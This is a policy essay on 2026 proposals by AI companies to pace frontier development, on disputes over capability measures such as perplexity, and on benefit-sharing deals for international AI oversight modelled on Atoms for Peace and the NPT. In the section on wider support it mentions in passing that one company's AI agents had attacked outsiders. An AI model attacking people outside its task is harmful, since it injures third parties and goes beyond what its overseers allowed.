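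None of this committed the companies to a particular speed. Berkowitz thought publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms it did not choose. The midterm elections were 51 days away, data centres were unpopular, and members of Congress were asking House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep them in session so they could respond.

Scott Singer, in his discussion with Leicht, saw it as enlightened self-interest, since the companies would learn more about the risks before going further. Both explanations may be right, because a company can want time for safety research and also prefer a slowdown it designed to one Congress imposes.

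### Who objected

President Trump told reporters the next day that the warnings were exaggerated and that "negative forces" were behind them, but didn't say whom he meant. He said "we can put guardrails" but wanted to protect America's lead over China. On Monday he said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*.

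Johnson opposed a moratorium because "China will overlap us". He said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, America would lose the race, which would threaten every American. He wanted technology companies to take the lead in making AI safer.

Amodei had tried to anticipate the objection that a slowdown would help China. He said that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead. That limit satisfies people who think America can give up some of its lead, but Trump and Johnson wanted to keep all of it. China's foreign ministry dismissed calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering". Singer thought this response reflected China's fear of American containment and might change if Chinese companies saw dangerous behaviour in their own models.

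David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, attacked the companies' motives. In a post quoted by MPR News, he told them to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He suspected they feared lawsuits over a damaging cyberattack. He wrote that if they did not slow down, everyone would know they had really wanted rules that favoured them.

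Sacks was right that any company can slow down by itself, but an agreement between competitors to do so could break competition law. Leicht noted that some people thought Trump could use those laws to stop the companies from coordinating. So the administration was telling the companies that they needed no permission, while it may have had the power to forbid the coordination they were asking for.

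Amodei had brought up cures himself, but his opponents' objections were about China, exaggeration and self-interest. None of them argued that slower AI would delay cures. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) gives the same reasons for Trump's refusal. It describes Congress as divided and major safety legislation as unlikely before a serious incident.

### Why the companies should set the pace at all

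Dave Karpf objected from the opposite direction. He granted that Amodei was probably sincere, but thought sincerity was no protection when a person's moral concerns conflicted with their commercial interests. He pointed out that Amodei was not worried enough about catastrophe to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. He thought each proposal sounded good in the abstract, suited Anthropic in practice, and could change whenever it hindered the company.

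Karpf was particularly critical of the embedded evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside large banks, but bank supervisors have power because the government requires their presence and can impose heavy fines. Karpf asked who would pay the evaluators, and how much. Anthropic was advertising entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argued that evaluators who earned a fifth of what the employees around them earned would eventually apply for jobs there, and that evaluators who were paid well by the company or its investors would depend on the people they were checking. He compared the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

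The problem is real, since an evaluator who hopes for a job at Anthropic may hesitate to write a damaging report. But Amodei had also called on governments to require the same access at every leading company, so he was not relying on goodwill alone. Karpf replies that Amodei wants the government to require all companies to do only what Anthropic already does.

The sequel that Amodei published at the end of November makes it harder to maintain that Anthropic wants only rules that favour it. He said that the federal law he outlined there should be a minimum that states could exceed. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes him as saying that companies should remain liable for harm even if they had complied with that law. Stricter state laws and lawsuits would both be expensive for Anthropic, and a company looking only for favourable rules would normally ask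 for protection from both.

### What the companies had done by December

The first joint result was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. In Basu's summary, its terms were to press ahead, "project optimism and police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation, and that Mark Zuckerberg stressed the need for the public to trust that the technology works as intended.

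Amodei later wrote that the accord supported steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Evaluators have since started work at Anthropic. He also welcomed a hotline that the United States and China had set up for reporting AI incidents. These steps make a slowdown easier to check and perhaps easier to negotiate, but a company could carry out all of them without slowing its AI development.

Anthropic set its first direct limits on its own speed on 30 November. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that the company was also delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei proposed that the law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could then extend.

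Olle Häggström, who had already called Bostrom's ideas about timing reckless, could hardly find words for the 14 days. In response to the first essay, he had compared AI developers to people driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. After the second, he thought 85 was more accurate. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposed that six more generations of models remained before the point of no return, in which case six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days.

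By the same calculation, six waits of 60 to 90 days under the proposed law would total 12 to 18 months, around the lower end of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had said would greatly reduce the risk. Either figure probably overstates the delay, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait. Anthropic's voluntary wait, however, is much too short by Amodei's own standard, and he called it a first small step.

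Häggström objects that Anthropic won't wait longer unless its rivals do too. He thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever others decide. He agrees with Sacks that the companies need nobody's permission, although Sacks evidently doubted there was much to fear. Amodei would reply that a company that stops alone hands the lead to someone less careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

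Shares in Anthropic, which had gone public that autumn, rose about 8 percent in early trading on the announcement. The rise did not support wolajacy's fear that any slowdown would scare the markets, but one morning's prices are poor evidence, and investors may have been relieved that the limits were so mild.

### OpenAI's limits and Kaplan's reply

Altman and Greg Brockman published a different proposal on the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that AI should give people as much power over their own lives as possible, and that this was the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far it surpasses people. They mentioned scientific discoveries, new businesses, treatments for disease and national security, and called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

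OpenAI's plan was for AI companies to agree on a limit to how capable AI may become relative to people. The limit would rise only after companies showed that they had adequate safeguards for going past it. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Amodei's plan would limit the speed of progress, while OpenAI's would also limit how capable AI can become at each stage. But each limit lasts only until someone shows that the safeguards are good enough, so the plan's effect depends on who decides whether they are.

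A limit also needs a number. Pachocki had suggested one a week earlier, in an interview covered by Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). He proposed to rely partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, its perplexity is

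(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

Suppose a language model gives two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. Their product is 1/16, whose square root is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had picked each word from four equally likely options. A better model has a lower perplexity. Companies could agree not to go below a certain perplexity on a fixed collection of text.

The measure's advantages are that it is a single number, companies can calculate it during training, and it tends to improve smoothly as they use more computing power. Kaplan knows this well, since he and Amodei co-wrote the 2020 paper on scaling laws that tracked a closely related quantity.

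Kaplan nevertheless disagreed with the proposal. In a reply for Anthropic on 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he published the company's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. This training can make a model much better at programming or hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company that had reached the perplexity limit could therefore keep making its models more capable and still obey the rule.

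Perplexity is also difficult to use for comparing AI with people, because by 2022 even fairly small language models were better than people at predicting text while being much worse at most work. A limit based on perplexity would need a further judgement about which perplexity corresponds to which dangerous abilities.

The exchange was more useful than the public agreement in September. Leicht had listed an agreed standard for paced development as the industry's first need, and had complained that few companies had engaged with the details. By December, two companies were publishing figures and criticising each other's measures, though they had not agreed on one.

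### Arguments from outside the companies

Some people who want much stricter limits on AI also begin with its benefits. The 2023 pause letter described an "AI summer" in which people would enjoy what existing AI could do while society adapted. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. The statement opens by saying that AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity. The institute argues that people can have many of these benefits without superintelligence, as in the *Keep The Future Human* plan.

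In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain traits that could lead to it, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. The libertarian magazine Reason argued that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. If that is right, the bill would remove existing benefits as well as delay new ones, and its sponsors could not say that halting frontier development would leave today's tools unaffected.

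Sanders talks about AI's benefits mostly in terms of who gets them. When he proposed a moratorium on new data centres in December 2025, he said it would give democracy time to catch up and help ensure the technology worked for everyone, not just the richest 1 percent. He has also argued that if AI makes workers more productive, they should get a 32-hour week without losing pay. Unlike Amodei, who fears that an accident will destroy the benefits, Sanders fears that a few very rich people will keep them. Slowing down would help prevent that only if Congress used the time to pass laws on wages, taxes or ownership, and safety research would not help.

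His version may be closer to what the public believes. Most Americans in Blue Rose's survey did not trust leaders who say that AI's gains will benefit everyone, and people who feel that way have little reason to worry that a pause would delay those gains. An argument about distribution also doesn't depend on predicting a catastrophe. But it applies to almost any technology that makes its owners rich, and by itself it doesn't explain why AI in particular needs a ban.

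### A wider coalition or weaker limits

Talk of benefits plausibly made it easier for the AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* to do so. These employees had chosen to build AI, and many own shares in their employers. They could sign a statement about realising AI's potential without concluding that their own work was a mistake. One signatory, John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed to help establish common knowledge that the industry might need ways to coordinate.

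The promised benefits do not seem to explain the new support, though. The 2023 letter also promised a bright future with AI, yet Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign it. By 2026 the models were more dangerous, one company's agents had attacked outsiders, and an election was approaching. The request was also milder, since the employees asked only for the tools to slow down and Amodei ruled out a halt. Any of these changes could explain the support better than a promise made both times.

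The promised benefits also did not win over the governments whose help the plan needs. Trump, Johnson and the Chinese foreign ministry all responded to a call for a slowdown, but Amodei's opening about cures had no visible effect on them. The White House accord came closest to a success, but Trump wanted the optimism much more than the slowdown.

There is more direct evidence that company leaders cite AI's benefits to reject stronger limits. Amodei gave three reasons why pausing would be infeasible and undesirable: the danger that authoritarian states would build AI first, AI's "great benefits", and his belief that AI can be safe. Altman and Brockman likewise moved from discussing new treatments to the need to keep building smarter AI. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely and considers Anthropic's precautions woefully inadequate, says his greatest frustration with Amodei's essays is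 that they open with AI's great potential. He complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that everything will turn out well if everyone does their job.

Mowshowitz has identified an important step in the argument, from large benefits to the claim that careful companies can make the risks small. The benefits do not show that this claim is true, and a reader who has just been thinking about cures may not notice that it needs its own defence. Amodei partly defends it by rejecting the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He is surely right that developers' choices affect the risk, but choices that lower it may still leave it very high.

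Amodei's refusal to pause may not have depended on the benefits. Anyone who believes that an authoritarian state would overtake a country that paused has reason enough not to pause. In 2023 he gave another reason, that there was nothing useful to do with the time a pause would provide. He would probably still oppose a unilateral halt if he stopped believing AI would lead to cures.

The companies also did not keep stronger limits out of the discussion. Sanders was already pushing for a ban when Amodei published his first essay, and Berkowitz described that ban as the more extreme alternative the companies faced. The companies' proposals then became stricter, moving from evaluators in September to waiting periods and capability limits in November. This suggests that hopeful language had not satisfied everyone who wanted more. Fear of China and a divided Congress seem to have held back binding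 limits more than hopeful language has so far.

The proposals may now be converging. In November Casar said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. Amodei wants a law to prevent full recursive self-improvement, although he would allow partial self-improvement after a wait. They disagree about whether to stop all frontier development, but a legislator could write and defend a bill on self-improvement without first settling that question or how soon AI will cure cancer.

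## Offering shared benefits in return for international oversight

An American ban on AI that builds better AI would do little about a foreign company training its models in Malaysia or Brazil. Other governments would have to adopt similar rules and let somebody check that they kept them. Benefit-sharing is one way to persuade them. The leading countries could offer chips, access to models, useful applications or part of the revenue in return.

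### What each side gives, and when

A country with no frontier AI developers, such as Kenya, can still support international oversight in return for shared benefits, even though it can't stop others from building a dangerous model. It can refuse to host developers who want to escape stricter rules elsewhere, stop smugglers from re-exporting chips, and promise to admit inspectors if a local company ever approaches the frontier. Some countries already have more to offer because the chip supply depends on them. Taiwan makes about 90 percent of advanced AI chips, and the only company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines is Dutch.

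Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, divide what the leaders in AI could give into resources for building AI (such as computing power and data), access to finished AI systems, and money. The receiving country would normally have to pass the laws and admit the inspectors at the start, while a share of the profits from very advanced AI might arrive decades later or never.

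Whether a country keeps to the deal depends heavily on how much of the benefit it would retain if it cheated. Suppose the benefits are worth 10 units a year for ten years and obeying the rules reduces that by 2 a year, so that obeying is worth 80 in total. If the country cheats, inspectors find out after a year and its suppliers cut it off. A country that only had access to models running in American data centres would then lose all further benefits and end up with 10. A country that had received chips and copies of the models might keep 80 percent of the yearly benefit, so cheating would be worth 10 + 9 × 8, or 82, not counting whatever it hoped to gain from the forbidden work.

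The receiving country has the opposite worry. If it gave up plans for its own AI industry and relied on remote access, a new US president could cut off that access and leave it with neither. It would feel safer keeping the chips and copies of the models within its borders, but that would worry its suppliers.

### Atoms for Peace and the treaty that followed

By December 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain had both tested nuclear weapons, and the United States could no longer hope to keep the technology to itself. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that the nuclear powers give uranium and other material from their stockpiles to a new international agency. The agency would share it with other nations for farming, medicine and other peaceful uses, according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Age Timeline* (1993). A British government file, Nonproarchive's *Pages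 3-4 from FO 371 110691* (2023), describes the plan as a central bank of nuclear fuel that could bring electricity to regions short of power.

Eisenhower's plan became known as Atoms for Peace. *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, by the political scientist Sophia Hatz and a co-author, describes it as a grand bargain in which countries would accept oversight and limits on weapons in exchange for peaceful technology. The paper adds that the plan was also a Cold War strategy for strengthening American technological leadership and containing Soviet influence.

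The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 but never became the uranium bank that Eisenhower had described. Countries mostly got reactors and fuel through separate agreements with suppliers. The agency's statute gives it two tasks: to spread the peaceful use of nuclear energy, and to check that countries don't use its help for military purposes. The tasks can support each other, because a government that wants a reactor has a reason to let inspectors in. They can also conflict, because officials whose job is to promote a technology may be slow to conclude that a customer is dangerous.

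The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made the bargain more explicit. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, as long as they keep that promise, and commits all members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful use. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could keep their weapons but committed to negotiate towards disarmament.

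Article IV does not list the technologies that a country may have. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and Iran has long cited the article to defend its enrichment programme. The United States has sometimes asked countries for more than the treaty requires. In an agreement completed in 2009, the United Arab Emirates agreed not to make nuclear fuel in return for American cooperation, and Taiwan later accepted the same terms, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center.

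A country that breaks the treaty faces no automatic penalty. The IAEA's board can report it to the UN Security Council, where the five recognised nuclear powers each have a veto. In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited the sites it had declared. The agency responded with an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but countries may decline to sign it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) treats this opt-out as a weakness of the system. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty and tested a bomb three years later.

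### Whether nuclear aid restrained or helped weapons programmes

*Spreading Temptation* (2009), by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, found that civilian nuclear aid helped to spread nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. A guest post for the Council on Foreign Relations gives examples. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a civilian reactor supplied by Canada. North Korea's weapons programme later benefited from civilian training that the Soviet Union had given its scientists, and South Africa's benefited from similar training provided by the United States.

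Nicholas Miller's 2017 article *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He accepts that a nuclear energy programme makes a country more capable of building a bomb. But he argues that it also draws attention, which makes other governments more likely to notice secret weapons work, and that it gives foreign suppliers something to take away. In the mid-1970s, for example, South Korea dropped its plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium, partly because the United States threatened to withhold finance for its power reactors.

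The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Fuhrmann studied cooperation agreements, while Miller studied countries' energy programmes. Only ten countries have built a nuclear weapon, so aid could considerably raise a country's chance of building one and still rarely lead to a bomb. It is also hard to tell how far aid caused the weapons programmes in Fuhrmann's data, because a government that secretly wanted a bomb had a good reason to ask for a reactor. In later research on the same agreements, Fuhrmann found that suppliers gave aid mainly for strategic reasons, such as strengthening allies and helping the enemies of their enemies. Countries that received aid for these reasons may be unusually likely to feel threatened and want a bomb.

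Neither study directly tests the exchange of aid for inspections. India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Canada had supplied the reactor in the 1950s on little more than a promise of peaceful use. India's 1974 test therefore shows the danger of aid without inspectors rather than a failure of the later bargain. The treaty's near-universal membership doesn't prove that the bargain worked either, because many members never wanted a bomb and others relied on American or Soviet protection.

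The most useful lesson for AI is probably from South Korea. Aid gave the United States influence there because South Korea still needed more aid, whereas Canada had much less influence over what India did with a reactor that was already running.

### Plans for an AI bargain

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who previously worked at OpenAI, openly modelled *Chips for Peace* (2024) on Eisenhower's plan. It proposes that the United States and its allies form a group whose members commit to regulating frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes, sharing its benefits (especially with members in the Global South), and keeping dangerous AI from countries that don't join. The sharing is meant to compensate members for the burden of the other two commitments. An international body would set standards, and national regulators would apply them. Inspectors and other members would check the results, and a country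 that broke the rules could lose its access to advanced chips and models.

O'Keefe says that nobody yet knows what a fair and attractive offer would contain, and that many people in the Global South think the IAEA's aid has fallen short of its promises. He therefore wants the receiving countries to take the lead in saying what they would accept. He also warns that a country might leave the agreement and keep its chips and models, so the benefits must be useful to members without helping them defect.

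Other plans offer different rewards. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggested a Frontier AI Collaborative that would build or buy AI systems with its members' money and distribute them to people private companies neglect. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a plan by Robert Trager and colleagues in which an international organisation would certify that countries enforce safety standards. Certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. This plan relies less on generosity, because a country would join to keep its access to certified countries' markets.

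*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out a plan in which the newest chips would first train a frontier model in a secure partnership led by the United States. Licensed companies or public bodies in the participating countries could have the chips afterwards. *Sharing the AI Windfall* treats benefits as something to trade. For example, the United States might let allies use its best unreleased models under supervision if they prevented weaponised AI from spreading within their own borders. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) want the two leading countries, the United States and China, to jointly back a single laboratory.

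| Plan | What countries share | With whom | On what condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe | Cheap access to models, computing power, cash | Members, above all poorer ones | Safety laws, and no dangerous AI for outsiders |
| *International Institutions for Advanced AI* | AI systems built or bought jointly | Members and neglected users | Less clearly defined |
| Trager and colleagues | Trade in AI products | Certified countries | Safety standards, and limits on trade with others |
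| *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* | Chips, after they have trained a frontier model | Licensed bodies in participating countries | A licence |
| *Sharing the AI Windfall* | Supervised model access, aid, security assurances | American allies and other partners | Steps against the spread of dangerous AI |
| Goldstein and Salib | A leading AI laboratory | The United States and China | Joint support for it |

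Most of these plans require something of countries that are behind in AI. Only some would also restrain the United States, and of these plans only Goldstein and Salib's starts with China. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a proposal by Robinson that also starts with the two rivals, calling for immediate talks between the United States and China on a UN-convened agency that would begin work by 2028.

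### Access that spreads dangerous capability

Sharing AI could spread the abilities that the rules are supposed to control. More people could use a powerful model to design a virus, and governments could use it to spy on their citizens. Dennis and colleagues add that sharing chips and know-how could bring more developers to the frontier, where they would have to compete on speed. Some countries want more developers at the frontier because they don't want to depend on foreign AI.

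Supporters of benefit-sharing reply that the danger depends on what countries share. A clinic can use a model over the internet without having a copy, and the company that runs the model can watch for misuse and cut off a user. Cloud companies could check whether a customer is training a large model or only running an existing one. Chips might eventually have built-in controls that block certain uses, though O'Keefe says nobody knows how well these would withstand a determined government.

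Electricity, internet connections and staff training are safer still, and in many places they are also more useful. Dennis and colleagues calculated that moderate use of a leading model in early 2025 cost about $18 a month, which was 9 percent of monthly GDP per person in India and 17 percent in Ethiopia. About a third of the world's population had no reliable internet access. But a supplier can't easily take back a fibre-optic cable, so these gifts may give it the least influence over what the recipient country does next.

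Inspection is also harder for AI. An IAEA inspector can measure enriched uranium and compare the amount with a country's records, but AI has no obvious equivalent of weapons-grade material. The same chips can run a hospital's software or train a model that attacks computer networks. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* warns that an "IAEA for AI" would copy the agency's form without the knowledge it relies on. O'Keefe agrees that the comparison between chips and enriched uranium is imperfect.

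Hatz and her co-author would rather base the bargain on what models can do. They suggest "if-then commitments", under which developers continue their work unless an evaluation finds an ability that governments have agreed is dangerous. This would let countries use AI for peaceful purposes without anyone having to decide which chips are for peaceful use. The proposal resembles the thresholds that ministers promised at Seoul and then dropped, so governments would still have to agree on thresholds and evaluators would still need access to the companies.

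### Promises that other countries may not believe

Rich countries have a poor record on promises of this kind. Dennis and colleagues note that in 2023 only five of 31 countries exceeded the UN target of spending 0.7 percent of national income on foreign aid. The nuclear powers still have thousands of warheads more than half a century after promising to negotiate on disarmament. Companies are no more reliable. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns so that anything above the cap would go to its non-profit parent, but later dropped the cap.

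Dennis and colleagues suggest making commitments legally binding before the profits exist. They also discuss an international fund that would buy shares in AI companies now and distribute the dividends. Such a fund would make the promise more believable, since a poor country would not depend on the American Congress voting for a new payment each year. But it would also give that country less reason to keep accepting oversight, unless the fund could stop paying a government that expelled inspectors.

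The threat to withhold benefits may be just as hard to believe. Dennis and colleagues think markets might spread many benefits anyway, and by early 2025 people in most of the world could download models close to the frontier for free. O'Keefe expects China to offer technological aid with fewer conditions. If the benefit is a medicine, enforcing the bargain would mean denying it to patients because their leaders had turned inspectors away, and few democracies would do that for long. A threat to withhold large supplies of new chips is more believable, because few countries can make them and data centres have to keep buying replacements.

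A country that gave in to such a threat might not see the arrangement as sharing. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use benefits to coerce weaker ones into policies against their own interests, or require them to buy cloud services from a single supplier. If the leading AI countries wrote the rules alone, other countries might reasonably suspect that the safety rules were meant to protect the leading countries' companies.

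### Countries that are already ahead

The Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly restrained countries that didn't yet have nuclear weapons. A similar bargain for AI would miss most of the danger, because the most capable models come from the United States and China. An agreement that sent inspectors to Kenya but not to California would have little effect on frontier development.

O'Keefe argues that the United States would first have to regulate its own developers to the same standard as other countries' developers. The present administration has only partly done this, since the audits in the White House accord don't give other governments the right to inspect American companies. O'Keefe also worries that governments might regulate their own military projects less strictly than private companies.

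The two leaders could also offer benefits to each other. In the race model, such sharing lowers enmity and makes developers more careful. Dennis and colleagues add that a United States with a very large lead might share some benefits with rivals to reassure them about their security. But they cite work by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which giving technology to a lagging country can encourage it to race by improving its chance of winning. Sharing revenue avoids that problem as long as the recipient doesn't spend the money on chips.

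A bargain that left out the United States and China could still be worth having. Dennis and colleagues name France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates as places where companies were pursuing frontier AI by January 2025. If those countries agreed to common rules, the United States and China would have fewer rivals to worry about when negotiating with each other, and developers would have fewer places to move to avoid regulation. This would make it easier for the two leading countries to agree to restraint, though it would not itself restrain them.

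### What the UN and the summits offer

International institutions have so far mostly offered benefits without asking for oversight in return. The UN's advisory body on AI supports benefit-sharing to promote development and self-determination in poorer countries. In July 2026 the UN held its first global forum on AI, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). Dennis and colleagues had suggested that the planned UN dialogue could host talks on benefit-sharing, but a discussion forum cannot supply chips or make anyone accept inspectors. The projects in the New Delhi declaration are also voluntary.

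Individual governments have used such offers mainly to gain partners, which is a much looser exchange than giving access to AI in return for inspections. The United States started a partnership in 2024 that pledged $100 million for AI skills and access in developing countries, and China made "shared benefits" a principle of its Global AI Governance Initiative. Dennis and colleagues present both as ways to gain partners who might later side with the country offering the benefits on AI policy.

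Many people who work on access to AI would not want stricter conditions attached to it. In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) start from the danger that AI will exclude billions of people, and look for ways to balance access with safety. Experts at a workshop held by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed public infrastructure for AI, inspired by India's digital payment system, that would make data and models widely available. Someone who wants to widen access has good reason to build safeguards into the technology, but little reason to deny it to people whose government refuses to sign a treaty about frontier models.

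### What the United States asks of its customers

The United States attaches conditions to its chip exports, but these don't cover the safety of what customers build with the chips. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled exports of chips and the most advanced models. The rule divided the world into three groups, with almost no restrictions on a few close allies (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025). The Trump administration never enforced it, and preferred to promote American technology abroad and make deals with individual countries.

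The main US programme for exporting AI offers foreign buyers complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) presumes that hardware meets its American content test if at least 51 percent of the value is American. It excludes companies controlled by countries of concern and asks sellers to describe their privacy and cybersecurity measures. But the listed criteria don't require the buyer's government to regulate frontier AI, test models or admit international inspectors.

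In November 2026 the Commerce Department chose the first 33 groups of sellers for its AI exports programme, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", now the administration's official name for AI of any kind. The chosen groups get diplomatic support, faster export reviews and referrals for federal financing. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) had urged the government to use the programme as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. If industry would pursue those deals anyway, the government is giving up a chance to ask for something in return.

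Qatar's agreement of 23 November comes closer to exchanging benefits for oversight. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) says that the United States will authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips by the end of 2028, with up to 100,000 for Qatar's national AI company and up to 200,000 for American-operated data centres in Qatar. Qatar must control physical and remote access to the chips and check who the customers are, and American officials will monitor its compliance. The announcement doesn't mention safety tests or limits on training dangerous models.

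A week earlier, the department had issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting American computing power abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or countries under American arms embargoes. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or lose access to future chips.

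These agreements and rules show that Washington can get some monitoring in return for chips, and that it has penalties ready for countries that don't cooperate. Their purpose is to keep computing power away from China and to keep business with American companies. Qatar also gave up little by agreeing to check its customers, and it might have refused a limit on its own company's models.

Still, a government can add safety conditions to a trade that began for commercial and strategic reasons. The United States has long used nuclear cooperation agreements both to help its nuclear industry and to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy Cooperation with Foreign Countries*. In 1978, 25 years after Eisenhower's speech and four years after India's test, Congress tightened the terms by requiring countries without nuclear weapons to accept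 international inspection of all their nuclear activities before they could import American reactors or fuel.
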